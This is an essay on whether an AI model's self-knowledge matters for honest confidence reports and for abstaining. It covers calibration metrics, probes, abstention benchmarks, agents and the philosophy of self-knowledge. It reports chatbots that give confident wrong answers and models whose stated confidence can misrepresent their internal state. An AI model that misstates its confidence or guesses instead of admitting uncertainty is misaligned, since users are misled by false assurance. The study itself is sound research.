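# Whether first-person self-knowledge matters for AI honesty and abstention

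## The question, and four ways to predict whether a model will be right

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly adding a small piece that is likely to follow what came before. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people use them to look up facts. Their wrong answers tend to sound like their right ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One gave a statistical-sounding phrase, another a closed-end investment fund, and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said "I don't know".

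Saying "I don't know" is a form of abstention, which *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as "the refusal to answer a query". (Models also abstain when an answer would be dangerous, which is a separate issue.) To abstain at the right times, a system needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The model can produce that estimate itself, or another program can produce it without access to the model's internals. If the two estimates are equally accurate, people disagree about whether it matters that the model's estimate is self-knowledge.

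### Four arrangements

Suppose a model drafts an answer to each question in a long factual list, such as SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions with known answers. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. For each question, a number between 0 and 1 then determines whether the user sees the draft or "I don't know". That number can come from four sources.

Arrangement A uses a self-report, in which the model states its confidence in words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed a model the question again with its own answer, then had it pick one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

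Arrangement B uses a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's activations (the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text). In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the model's answer would be right. This kind of probe produces its estimate before the model starts to answer.

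Arrangement C is an outside predictor that has learned from the model's graded past responses and has no access to its activations. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a separate language model on about 10,000 graded responses. They then gave it a new question and response, asked whether the response was correct, and took the probability it assigned to "yes".

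Arrangement D is a relayed score. An outside predictor's number goes into the model's prompt, and the model repeats it to the user, for example by saying "I'm about 60% sure." *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020) describes a similar setup in an early chatbot. A separate calibrator estimated the probability that the chatbot's answer was correct, and that estimate determined how confident the chatbot would sound. The share of confidently worded answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%.

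If all four arrangements were equally accurate, would anything important still differ between them? That depends on what "accurate" means, since it can mean more than one thing.

### What equal accuracy means

All four numbers are correctness predictions, which estimate the probability that a given model's answer to a given question is right. A prediction of 0.7 for the Rosenblatt question means an estimated 70% chance that the model has named the right person. Typically, a model abstains when the prediction falls below a cut-off. If it attempts 60 out of 100 questions and gets 54 right, it is right on 90% of its attempts and 54% of all the questions.

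Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the plainest case: a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration. The usual measure of failure, expected calibration error, sorts the $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

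$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 200 answers and gets 160 right, and assigns 0.5 to another 100 and gets 50 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, and the calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers, is about 0.07.

A well-calibrated model can still be unable to judge when to abstain. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model which gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Any cut-off would make it answer every question or none. The model lacks discrimination, which researchers usually measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right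 answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Adding 0.1 to every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on how the answers are ranked.

Two predictors can therefore tie on one measure and not on the other. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated confidence of the same forecasting model. Their AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe's calibration error was 0.044 and the stated confidence's was 0.093. A model and an outside predictor can also nearly tie. In *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), a second model that saw only DeepSeek's written reasoning identified DeepSeek's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851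 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. So the stipulation is plausible, but it has to cover both calibration and discrimination.

Two predictors with the same averages can still disagree about particular questions, so the cleanest version of the thought experiment has all four arrangements give the same number for every question. With the same cut-off, the user then sees the same answers and refusals under every arrangement. Any remaining difference between the arrangements must be in something other than how accurately they predict whether the model is right.

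### What philosophers have thought special about self-knowledge

The suspicion that something does remain comes from the human case. In philosophy, "self-knowledge" usually means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one believes, wants or feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026), most philosophers since Descartes have thought it markedly different from knowledge of the outside world, though they disagree about what the difference is.

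Self-knowledge may be special because people seem less likely to be wrong about what they are thinking than about what is in the next room. Few philosophers today think people are infallible about their own minds. The encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who wrongly believes that she distrusts her mother because her therapist told her so. Self-knowledge may instead be special because a person can find out what she thinks in a way that nobody else can use, perhaps by some kind of inward attention. Edward Mark distinguishes these two ideas in *Looking Without to See Within*, on the Blog of the APA. He calls access to one's own mind "privileged" if the resulting beliefs are more likely to amount to knowledge, and "peculiar" if the method is not available to others in the same way.

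Another idea is agency. Some philosophers hold that believing and intending are things people do and must answer for, unlike itches, which just happen to them. The last idea is authority. If someone says "I believe that it's raining", it is ordinarily inappropriate to reply "no, you don't". On one view, this reflects a social rule about how to treat speakers, regardless of how reliable they are. According to the encyclopedia, such a view is not, strictly speaking, about self-knowledge.

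Of these marks, only security is a claim about accuracy. A method can be exclusive to one person and still work badly, and a community can defer to speakers who are often mistaken. Agency is indirectly connected to accuracy. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that people predict their own behaviour well partly because they can make their predictions come true. A model might have something like that power over "I will decline questions about drug doses", but it can't change who won an award in 2010.

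The accuracy at stake in security is about one's own mind, but whether a draft answer is correct depends only partly on anyone's mind.

### Correctness and confidence

Whether the model's answer about the award is right depends on both what the model says and who won, so an outsider who knows more about the award is well placed to predict it. An outsider who does not know the winner can still learn a good deal from the question. Ashuach and colleagues divide the information in a model's activations into a public part and a private part. The public part consists of features of the question, such as its subject and the kinds of things it mentions, which any model reading it could detect. The private part consists of states peculiar to the one model, such as whether it retrieved the fact from memory. A predictor that has only the public part can still learn that the model usually gets questions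 about obscure prizes wrong.

A model's confidence, by contrast, is a fact about the model alone. One way to measure it is to ask the same question many times and see how consistent the answers are. Suppose the model names the same wrong person in 95 runs out of 100. Someone with the answer key would put the probability that this answer is right near 0, while an accurate report of the model's confidence would be near 0.95. Yona and colleagues base their proposal on this difference. They argue that a model may be unable to tell when it is wrong but can in principle tell when it is uncertain, because that requires its words to match its own internal state rather than the world. They use the term "honest mistakes" for errors that a model makes with real confidence and reports with matching confidence.

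The distinction is easy to miss because the two quantities can be equal on average. If a model's intrinsic confidence is well calibrated, 60% of the answers it holds with 60% confidence are right, and "confidence score" can refer to either quantity. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that research on stated confidence similarly confuses whether a model is uncertain with whether it puts its uncertainty into words accurately.

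Kumaran and colleagues measured a question's difficulty separately from a model's confidence in its answer. For difficulty, they ran GPT-4o on each question 20 times with the answer options in different positions and counted how often it was right. For confidence, they took the calibrated probability that a model gave its chosen option in a single run. They note that even with perfect calibration, the two measures would agree only on average. They also found that the models' verbal confidence was worse than these output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. It still carried information about the models, because it helped to predict which questions they would decline when they had the option.

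The stipulation held fixed only accuracy about correctness, so it leaves open whether the model reports its own confidence truthfully. Most listeners will take a model that says "I'm 60% sure" to be describing its state of mind, whereas an outside predictor that assigns 0.6 to the same answer makes no such claim. If the model would in fact repeat that answer 95 times in 100, 0.6 can be a good prediction of correctness but a false report of the model's confidence.

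### Speaking as "I" and seeing inside

Only the person who says "I" can observe their own mind from the inside, and everyone else has to rely on what that person says and does. With a language model, someone other than the speaker can have an inside view, because developers can record the model's activations.

| Arrangement | Who speaks | Does the number draw on the model's own confidence or knowledge? |
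|---|---|---|
| A: self-report | The model, in the first person | Open to dispute |
| B: probe | A classifier, in the third person | It can, through the activations |
| C: outside predictor | A separate system, in the third person | No |
| D: relayed score | The model, in the first person | No |

The probe is a third-person observer with access to the model's internal states. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed that a mechanism for detecting mental states could in principle be linked to someone else's mind, as a sort of telepathic scanner. Researchers routinely do this with models whose activations are available, though it remains a thought experiment for human minds.

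The relayed score is the reverse, a first-person report that uses no information from inside the model. Kate's belief about her mother is similar, because it rests on what her therapist told her. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives an even closer parallel. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, shows him the thermometer when he wakes, and asks whether he has a fever. He answers correctly about himself without introspecting.

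*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a report to show introspective awareness. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different description. The state must influence the report internally, not through the model's reading of its own earlier output. And the model must in some way register the state before describing it. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training taught it the phrase is accurate but not grounded. The relayed score isn't grounded either, because if the model held its answer more or less firmly but the number in the prompt stayed the same, it would still say 60%. The model does use its activations to read and repeat the number, but it uses them for everything, so this doesn't make the report introspective.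 *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the general point with sentiment analysis, which also runs on activations and which nobody considers introspection.

The self-report row of the table is hard to interpret because the model may be drawing on its own state, or it may be noticing that the question looks obscure, which any well-read outsider could do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "privileged access hypothesis" for the claim that a model, under suitable prompting, can reach internal variables that outside study of its behaviour cannot reliably recover. Song and colleagues instead require the model's route to the information to be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, a self-report that beat every observer of inputs and outputs might still not count as privileged if a probe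 of the model's internals was as reliable and needed no more computation. Singh and colleagues think even privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold could be reliably right without monitoring anything as a state of its own.

There are four positions on whether it matters how a model's probability of being right was produced, when different methods give the same number. The first is that the source does not matter for abstention, because a decision to answer or decline is exactly as good as the probability behind it. The second is a demanding view of honesty, which requires a speaker who says "I'm 60% sure" to know this first-hand, something a relayed score can never provide. The third is a more permissive view, which requires only that the words match the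 model's internal state, however the match comes about. The fourth comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to extract what a model represents about the world when its questioners cannot check it. On this view, a good record of predicting correctness cannot replace access to those representations, since nobody can grade the answers that matter most.

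## The case that only accuracy matters for abstention

The view that the source of a probability makes no difference to abstention rests on a short calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the draft answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c$$

This beats the 0 for abstaining exactly when

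$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the system should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5. If the penalty is three times the reward, the cut-off rises to 0.75, and at nine times it is 0.9. The engineer C. K. Chow published this kind of rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) traces the cut-offs now used for language models back to Chow's work.

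The rule uses only two numbers, the penalty $c$ and the probability $p$. The penalty depends on what the answer is for. Giving the wrong name for the 2010 Rosenblatt Award matters less in a quiz than in an obituary. The probability depends on evidence, but the derivation is the same whether that evidence comes from the model's activations or from a table of how often the model has been wrong about obscure prizes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the system as two separate parts, a classifier that produces an answer and a selection function that determines whether to release it. This formal definition does not require the classifier to compute its own selection function.

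The rule also doesn't require an exact probability, only a predictor that puts each answer on the correct side of the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the cut-off is 0.8, it makes no difference whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96.

### When two predictors are interchangeable

Selective prediction, the field that grew out of Chow's rule, describes a system that may abstain by two quantities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, define them for language models: coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Let $S$ be the predictor's score, and let $Y$ be 1 if the draft is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the system answers whenever $S$ exceeds a cut-off $\tau$, then

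$$\text{coverage} = P(S>\tau), \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{P(Y=0,\; S>\tau)}{P(S>\tau)}$$

Both formulas depend only on the joint distribution of $S$ and $Y$, meaning how often each score occurs with a right answer and with a wrong one. So if a self-report and an outside predictor have the same joint distribution with correctness, they give the same risk at every coverage level. They also get the same average score for every penalty $c$, since that score is $P(Y=1, S>\tau) - c\,P(Y=0, S>\tau)$. This theorem is the exact form of the claim that only accuracy matters.

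The two predictors may still decline different questions, which is harmless if all mistakes are equally serious. If mistakes about drug doses are more serious than mistakes about prizes, the predictors also have to match within each subject.

Equal AUROC is a weaker condition. Suppose a model has drafted eight answers, four right (R) and four wrong (W), and two predictors rank them from most to least likely to be right:

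| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor X | R | R | R | W | W | W | W | R |
| Predictor Y | W | R | R | R | R | W | W | W |

Each predictor ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 12 of the 16 pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. With a penalty of 3, the best use of X is to answer its top three questions, which earns 3 points. The best use of Y is to answer its top five, which earns 4 − 3 = 1 point. With a penalty of 0.5, X still earns 3 points but Y earns 3.5. Their risk curves cross because X makes fewer errors than Y in its top three answers (none versus one) but more in its top five (two versus one). So the near-tie in AUROC between DeepSeek's stated confidence and the second model that read its reasoning doesn't establish that the two would be equally useful for abstention.

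Some experimental evidence suggests that the decision to abstain can be moved outside the model without loss. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, a training method that teaches the model to decide for itself when to abstain, with a filter that left the model unchanged and withheld answers whose confidence score fell below a cut-off. TruthRL rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives 0 for abstaining. The filter used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the model's answer varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. They set the cut-off so that both systems answered the same share of questions, then measured the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, this was 84.29% for TruthRL and 84.64% for the filter. When the filter instead used a cruder score, the probability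 the model assigned to its own words, the figure was only 59.47%.

TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, because the training had also improved its answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model for accuracy alone and added a probe-based filter, its risk was on average 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's. This result is more about where the decision to abstain is made than where the information comes from. Semantic entropy and probes both use information from the model itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether a predictor without access to the model would have done as well.

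### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 750 right, earning 1 point for each right answer and losing 3 for each wrong one. Its score is 750 − 750 = 0, the same as if it had refused every question. Now suppose the model flags the answers it rates as doubtful, which are 200 of the 250 wrong answers and 150 of the 750 right ones. If the system withholds the flagged answers, 600 right answers and 50 wrong ones remain, for a score of 600 − 150 = 450.

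An outside predictor that flags 200 wrong answers and 150 right ones also scores 450. When the penalty is fixed, matching these two counts is enough to match the score. Whether outside predictors are this good is an empirical question, but if they are, a user who wants to maximise the score has no reason to prefer the model's flags.

It does not follow that one of the two is redundant. Suppose they agree on 160 of the wrong answers and 100 of the right ones. The questions then fall into three groups:

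| Flagged by | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 550 | 10 | 98% |
| One only | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Both | 100 | 160 | 38% |

With a cut-off of 0.75, only the top group is worth answering. Abstaining when either predictor flags the answer scores 550 − 30 = 520, which is 70 more than using either predictor alone. If the penalty were 1, the cut-off would be 0.5 and the middle group would be worth answering too. The system should then abstain only when both predictors flag the answer, which scores 650 − 90 = 560, compared with 550 for either alone.

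This gives a developer a good reason to keep collecting self-reports even after an outside predictor is as accurate as they are. It is still consistent with the view that only accuracy matters, because the extra points come from the two predictors making different mistakes. Two outside predictors whose mistakes overlapped to the same degree would produce the same gain.

### What weak discrimination costs

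The predictors in this example are fairly good. Yona and colleagues estimated the effect of weaker ones by simulating confidence scores for a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. The scores were well calibrated but had an AUROC of only 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers, or about 390 out of 750. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, or 210 answers, and it fell below 5% only once the AUROC reached 0.95.

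Yona and colleagues report that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so most current systems would lose many right answers if they had to meet a strict error target. The estimate of that loss comes from a simulation, and other score distributions with the same AUROC would give different losses, as the eight-answer example suggests. For this reason, Yona and colleagues advise against relying on AUROC and want researchers to plot the whole curve of right answers lost against errors removed.

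A strict target can also be a mistake in itself. The filter that scored 450 points left 50 wrong answers among 650, an error rate of 7.7%. With a penalty of 3, lowering that rate raises the score only if the filter withholds fewer than three right answers for each additional wrong one. Someone who holds that only accuracy matters can therefore agree that abstention loses many right answers and still say that the remedy is to separate right answers from wrong ones more accurately, using information from any source.

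### How tests score abstention

Most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining. Under the reject rule, this means the penalty for a wrong answer is 0 and the cut-off is 0, so the best policy is always to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They also show how much this can distort a comparison. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, with 20.6% of questions right against 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

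Their remedy, first proposed in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is to state the scoring rule in the prompt. (For a confidence cut-off of 0.75, the preprint gives a penalty of 2 for errors. The correct figure is 3, as in the later version.) The prompt gives credit for abstaining instead of penalising errors, but the effect is the same. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. In February 2026 they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the cut-off rose, but at cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.9 they all still scored worse than a program that always says "I don't know".

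Other tests set the penalty differently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores models on 6,000 questions with an index from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed, and tells the model that a right answer earns 4 points while a wrong one loses 0.5, 1 or 2. The corresponding cut-offs for answering are only 11%, 20% and 33%, so a model that mistakenly gives one of the remaining options a 40% chance is following the rule when it answers. Its mistake is in the estimate, and a test that counts only abstentions can't distinguish a bad estimate from a bad decision.

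*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention in a way that requires little self-knowledge. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, for reasons such as a false premise or a missing detail. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A careful reader can notice the omission without knowing anything about the model that will answer. The main exception is questions whose answers have changed since the model's training data ended, where it helps to know when that was. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Among the 20 models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, size made almost no difference, and two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their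 counterparts without it.

All these tests grade the reply and not how the system arrived at it, which is the right method on the accuracy view. But Moon shows that a count of abstentions can still mislead. He gave 12 versions of small open models the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a cut-off of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, which shows that the models were responding to the wording and not to the cut-off.

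Moon then told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it. The models scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the cut-off for answering and 1 means following it. A lack of self-knowledge could not have caused the low score, because the models had been given the probability. Applying the cut-off with ordinary software avoids this problem, since raising the cut-off can never lead the software to answer more questions.

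However, when Moon fitted such a filter on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it did worse at a cut-off of 0.75 than simply adding the line about abstaining. Two predictors that match on one population of questions may differ in accuracy on another. A defender of the accuracy view can correctly reply that such predictors were never equally accurate. But then the stipulation of equal accuracy has to cover questions that nobody has graded yet, which is much harder to check than a tie on a benchmark.

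### Agents that must decide in mid-task

So far the system has had only one decision to make, about a finished draft. An agent, a model that uses tools such as web search to complete a task in many steps, must repeatedly decide whether to look something up, whether to trust what it finds and when to stop. Yona and colleagues argue that the model's awareness of its own uncertainty should control these choices. Without it, the software around the model must rely on crude rules, such as searching for every question of a certain type. A filter on the final answer can't fix this, because by then the agent has already run searches it didn't need or skipped ones it did.

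The reply is that an outside predictor can run at every step. The reject rule extends naturally to this case. Stopping with a probability $p$ of being right is worth

$$V(p) = \max\bigl(0,\; (1+c)\,p - c\bigr)$$

because the agent can always abstain. If a search costs $k$ points and would raise the probability to $q$, it pays when $V(q) - k > V(p)$. With a penalty of 3, a search that raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 is worth up to 0.6 points, while one that raises it from 0.95 to 0.97 is worth only 0.08. A search can also do harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that irrelevant or conflicting results add uncertainty of their own, so $q$ can be lower than $p$. As before, the formula doesn't specify who estimates these quantities.

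Outside controllers of this kind already exist. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one that scores how useful each batch of search results is. It tells the agent to stop searching after several useless batches in a row, and to search once more if the agent tries to stop too soon. Otherwise the agent decides whether to keep searching.

Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, went further. Instead of consulting the model, they decided whether to search using facts about the question, such as its type and how many people read the Wikipedia pages of the things it mentions. On each of six sets of questions, at least one group of these features did about as well as methods based on the model's uncertainty, with fewer calls to the model but somewhat more searches. Adding the uncertainty signals to these features didn't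 help, so the two sources were closer to substitutes here than in the 520-point example.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using the popularity features to decide when to search gave correct answers 49.8% of the time. But this method searched for 92% of the questions, and searching every time would have scored 49.6%. An uncertainty measure reached 50.6% while searching for only 58%. Perfect decisions about when to search would have given 60.8%, far above both kinds of predictor. The experiment also used only one small model.

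The objection also assumes that an agent has useful self-knowledge mid-task, but Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found little. They had five open models carry out long research tasks and state their confidence at every step. At the end, stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the model's word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and combining five signals did no better. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, agents announced a new approach in 87% of their runs, so confidence in the old approach was a poor guide to the outcome. An outside predictor would face the same difficulty. An agent that can't predict whether it will succeed may still be able to tell that it needs to look up a date, but the study did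 not measure this.

Signals that an outsider can see during a run sometimes predict failure too late to be much use. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state, at each step, the probability that its current attempt would succeed. In three simulated environments, its reports had AUROCs of 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. A formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the output had AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, scoring higher in two of the three. But step count works mainly because long attempts tend to fail. In the first few steps, when stopping would save the most, it is no better than chance. After Hathidara removed the influence of step count and length, the agent's reports still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so the training had given them some information that the formula lacked.

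Predictors that use a model's internal activations can also be more accurate than those that use only its output. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared activation-based predictors with the calibrator from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), which uses confidence signals from the agent's output over a whole run. Across three coding models and three kinds of task, the better of two activation-based methods had a higher AUROC in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.14. If that advantage holds up, a filter restricted to outputs is less accurate for these agents, and the activation-based predictor is the better choice if only accuracy matters. This is not a reason to prefer a self-report, since the predictor uses the model's internal states without the model having to know or say anything about them.

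Step-by-step prediction takes more computation than a single final check and creates more chances for false alarms. The BrowseComp runs in the study by Li and colleagues averaged about 32 steps, so a predictor that checks every step makes about 32 predictions per run, while a final filter makes one. If a predictor has a 2% chance of wrongly halting a promising run at each step, and its errors are independent, it will halt almost half of all promising runs before step 32. The same calculation applies if the agent halts because of its own doubts. Either an outside predictor or the agent itself may need less extra computation, depending on how each gets its estimate. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) notes that some uncertainty methods need additional model calls, which can take more computation than the searches they avoid.

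For long research tasks, Li and colleagues found that letting an agent finish, and restarting it if its final confidence was low, worked better than interrupting it based on its confidence along the way. Where that holds, the important decision comes once the answer is complete, when an outside filter can evaluate it.

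## The case that honesty requires knowing one's own mind from the inside

A filter that withholds doubtful answers can work well without anyone asking whether it is honest. But a model that tells a user "I'm 60% sure" is making an assertion, and people judge assertions by honesty as well as accuracy. A friend who directs a visitor to a café, not knowing that it closed last week, is honest even though she is wrong. If she tries to mislead the visitor but misreads the map and gives the correct directions by mistake, she is still being dishonest.

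Marcus and Schwenkler (2019), in *Assertion and Transparent Self-Knowledge*, argue that honesty also depends on how speakers know their own beliefs. They write about people, but their argument would apply to any machine that makes assertions.

### Following a rule or merely conforming to it

Marcus and Schwenkler's argument starts from a rule: "Assert that p only if you believe that p", where p is any claim. They accept that it may sometimes be best to break the rule, for example to protect people hiding in an attic. A person can conform to a rule without following it, like a driver who has never heard of the speed limit but happens to drive slowly. Following a rule means letting it guide what one does, and they argue that this requires grasping whether the rule's condition holds. To follow this rule, then, a speaker must grasp whether she believes p. A speaker with no grasp of her own beliefs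 might therefore say only things she believes and still not be speaking honestly.

To support this, they describe a man who believes deep down that his childhood was unhappy but has repressed the belief. Whenever he thinks about his childhood, he concludes that it was happy. A friend tells him about her miserable childhood and, to seem sympathetic, he says that his was unhappy too. He has said what he believes, but he was trying to mislead her, so he wasn't honest.

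Marcus and Schwenkler then give the man more and more knowledge of his belief. First, a psychic tells him that he believes his childhood was unhappy, and he takes her word for it. In the next version, a skilled therapist tells him the same thing on excellent evidence, so he knows that he has the belief. In the last version, he works it out from his own private thoughts and feelings. He notices that his mind wanders when people ask about his childhood, and that although he loves cinema, he never feels like watching films about difficult childhoods. They claim that even then he can't honestly assert that his childhood was unhappy, because everything he has learned is about his state of mind rather than his childhood.

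They explain the difference with two characters from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Zoe believes there is an elephant in her bathtub and calls the zookeeper. Silas believes there is one in his and calls his psychiatrist. Zoe acts on what she believes, while Silas acts on the fact that he believes it. Honest assertion is like Zoe's call, while the man who learned of his belief from a therapist is in Silas's position.

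Marcus and Schwenkler conclude that the self-knowledge needed for honesty can't rest on evidence about oneself, even private evidence. They take their alternative from Gareth Evans, who observed that when you're asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as when you're asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this kind of self-knowledge "transparent" because the believer looks through the belief to the world. Marcus and Schwenkler don't commit to any account of how such knowledge is possible.

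This requires more than first-hand information. Suppose a model could inspect its own activations and found a strong tendency to name a certain person as the 2010 winner of the Rosenblatt Award. It would be like the man studying his taste in films. It could honestly report the tendency, but it couldn't honestly assert, on that basis alone, that this person won.

### Is self-knowledge what the man lacks?

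These cases have a simpler explanation. The man recognises no grounds for thinking his childhood was unhappy, so when he says it was, he isn't trying to tell the truth. Perhaps his only fault is failing to follow the rule "assert only what is true". To follow that rule, a speaker has to judge whether p is true, and judging that p is true is just believing it. She doesn't seem to need any further knowledge about her belief.

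Marcus and Schwenkler reply that the truth rule and the belief rule, properly understood, are the same rule. Someone who aims at the truth must understand herself to be doing so, and if she turns out to be wrong, she can still say in her defense that she believed what she said. This is plausible for reflective adults, but less so for a small child who says there is a dog in the garden and has no concept of belief. Some philosophers would accept that such a child is neither sincere nor insincere, but others will see the example as a reason to doubt the requirement.

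The argument also gives little support for the step from "not by accident" to "with knowledge". The example of the man who misleads his friend shows that an accidental match between words and belief is not enough for honesty. But suppose a speaker's beliefs reliably cause her assertions, and she stays silent when she has no belief. Her words then match her beliefs, and not by accident, even if she never thinks about her own mind. In *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, Barnett similarly holds that people can do what rationality requires without knowing that they are doing it. Marcus and Schwenkler would call this conforming to the rule rather than following it. The central disagreement between their view and the more permissive one is whether honesty requires following the rule.

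### Self-blindness

Marcus and Schwenkler call a speaker who can't tell what she believes "self-blind", a term from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Parrott (2017) explains in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* that a self-blind creature understands what beliefs and desires are but can find out about its own only as an observer would, for example by watching its behaviour. Shoemaker argued that no rational being could be in this condition.

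*Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) describes Shoemaker's main argument, which concerns George, a man who is as intelligent and rational as anyone else but supposedly self-blind. Because George is rational, he avoids sentences that might give him away, such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it is." He notices what G. E. Moore pointed out, that such sentences are absurd to assert even though they can be true. He also works out that he should answer "Do you believe it's raining?" the same way as "Is it raining?" As a result, nothing he says or does reveals his condition. Shoemaker then asks how we could be sure that everyone isn't like George, and concludes that the idea of a rational but self-blind person is absurd.

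Byrne and Paul are not convinced. Suppose George's cat comes in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but he notices himself leaving without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. The cat and the forecast suggest that it's raining, while his behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it is. Shoemaker replies that the evidence about George's beliefs should include the fact that he has such good evidence of rain. But to have that evidence, George must believe that the cat is wet, and to take it into account he would have to know that he believes this, which a self-blind person can't simply assume.

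They also ask why Shoemaker hasn't described a way of faking self-knowledge. Even if George does have self-knowledge, his reasoning may only be a backup for a faculty that most people have. People with red-green colour blindness similarly use other cues, so successfully that nobody discovered the condition until 1798.

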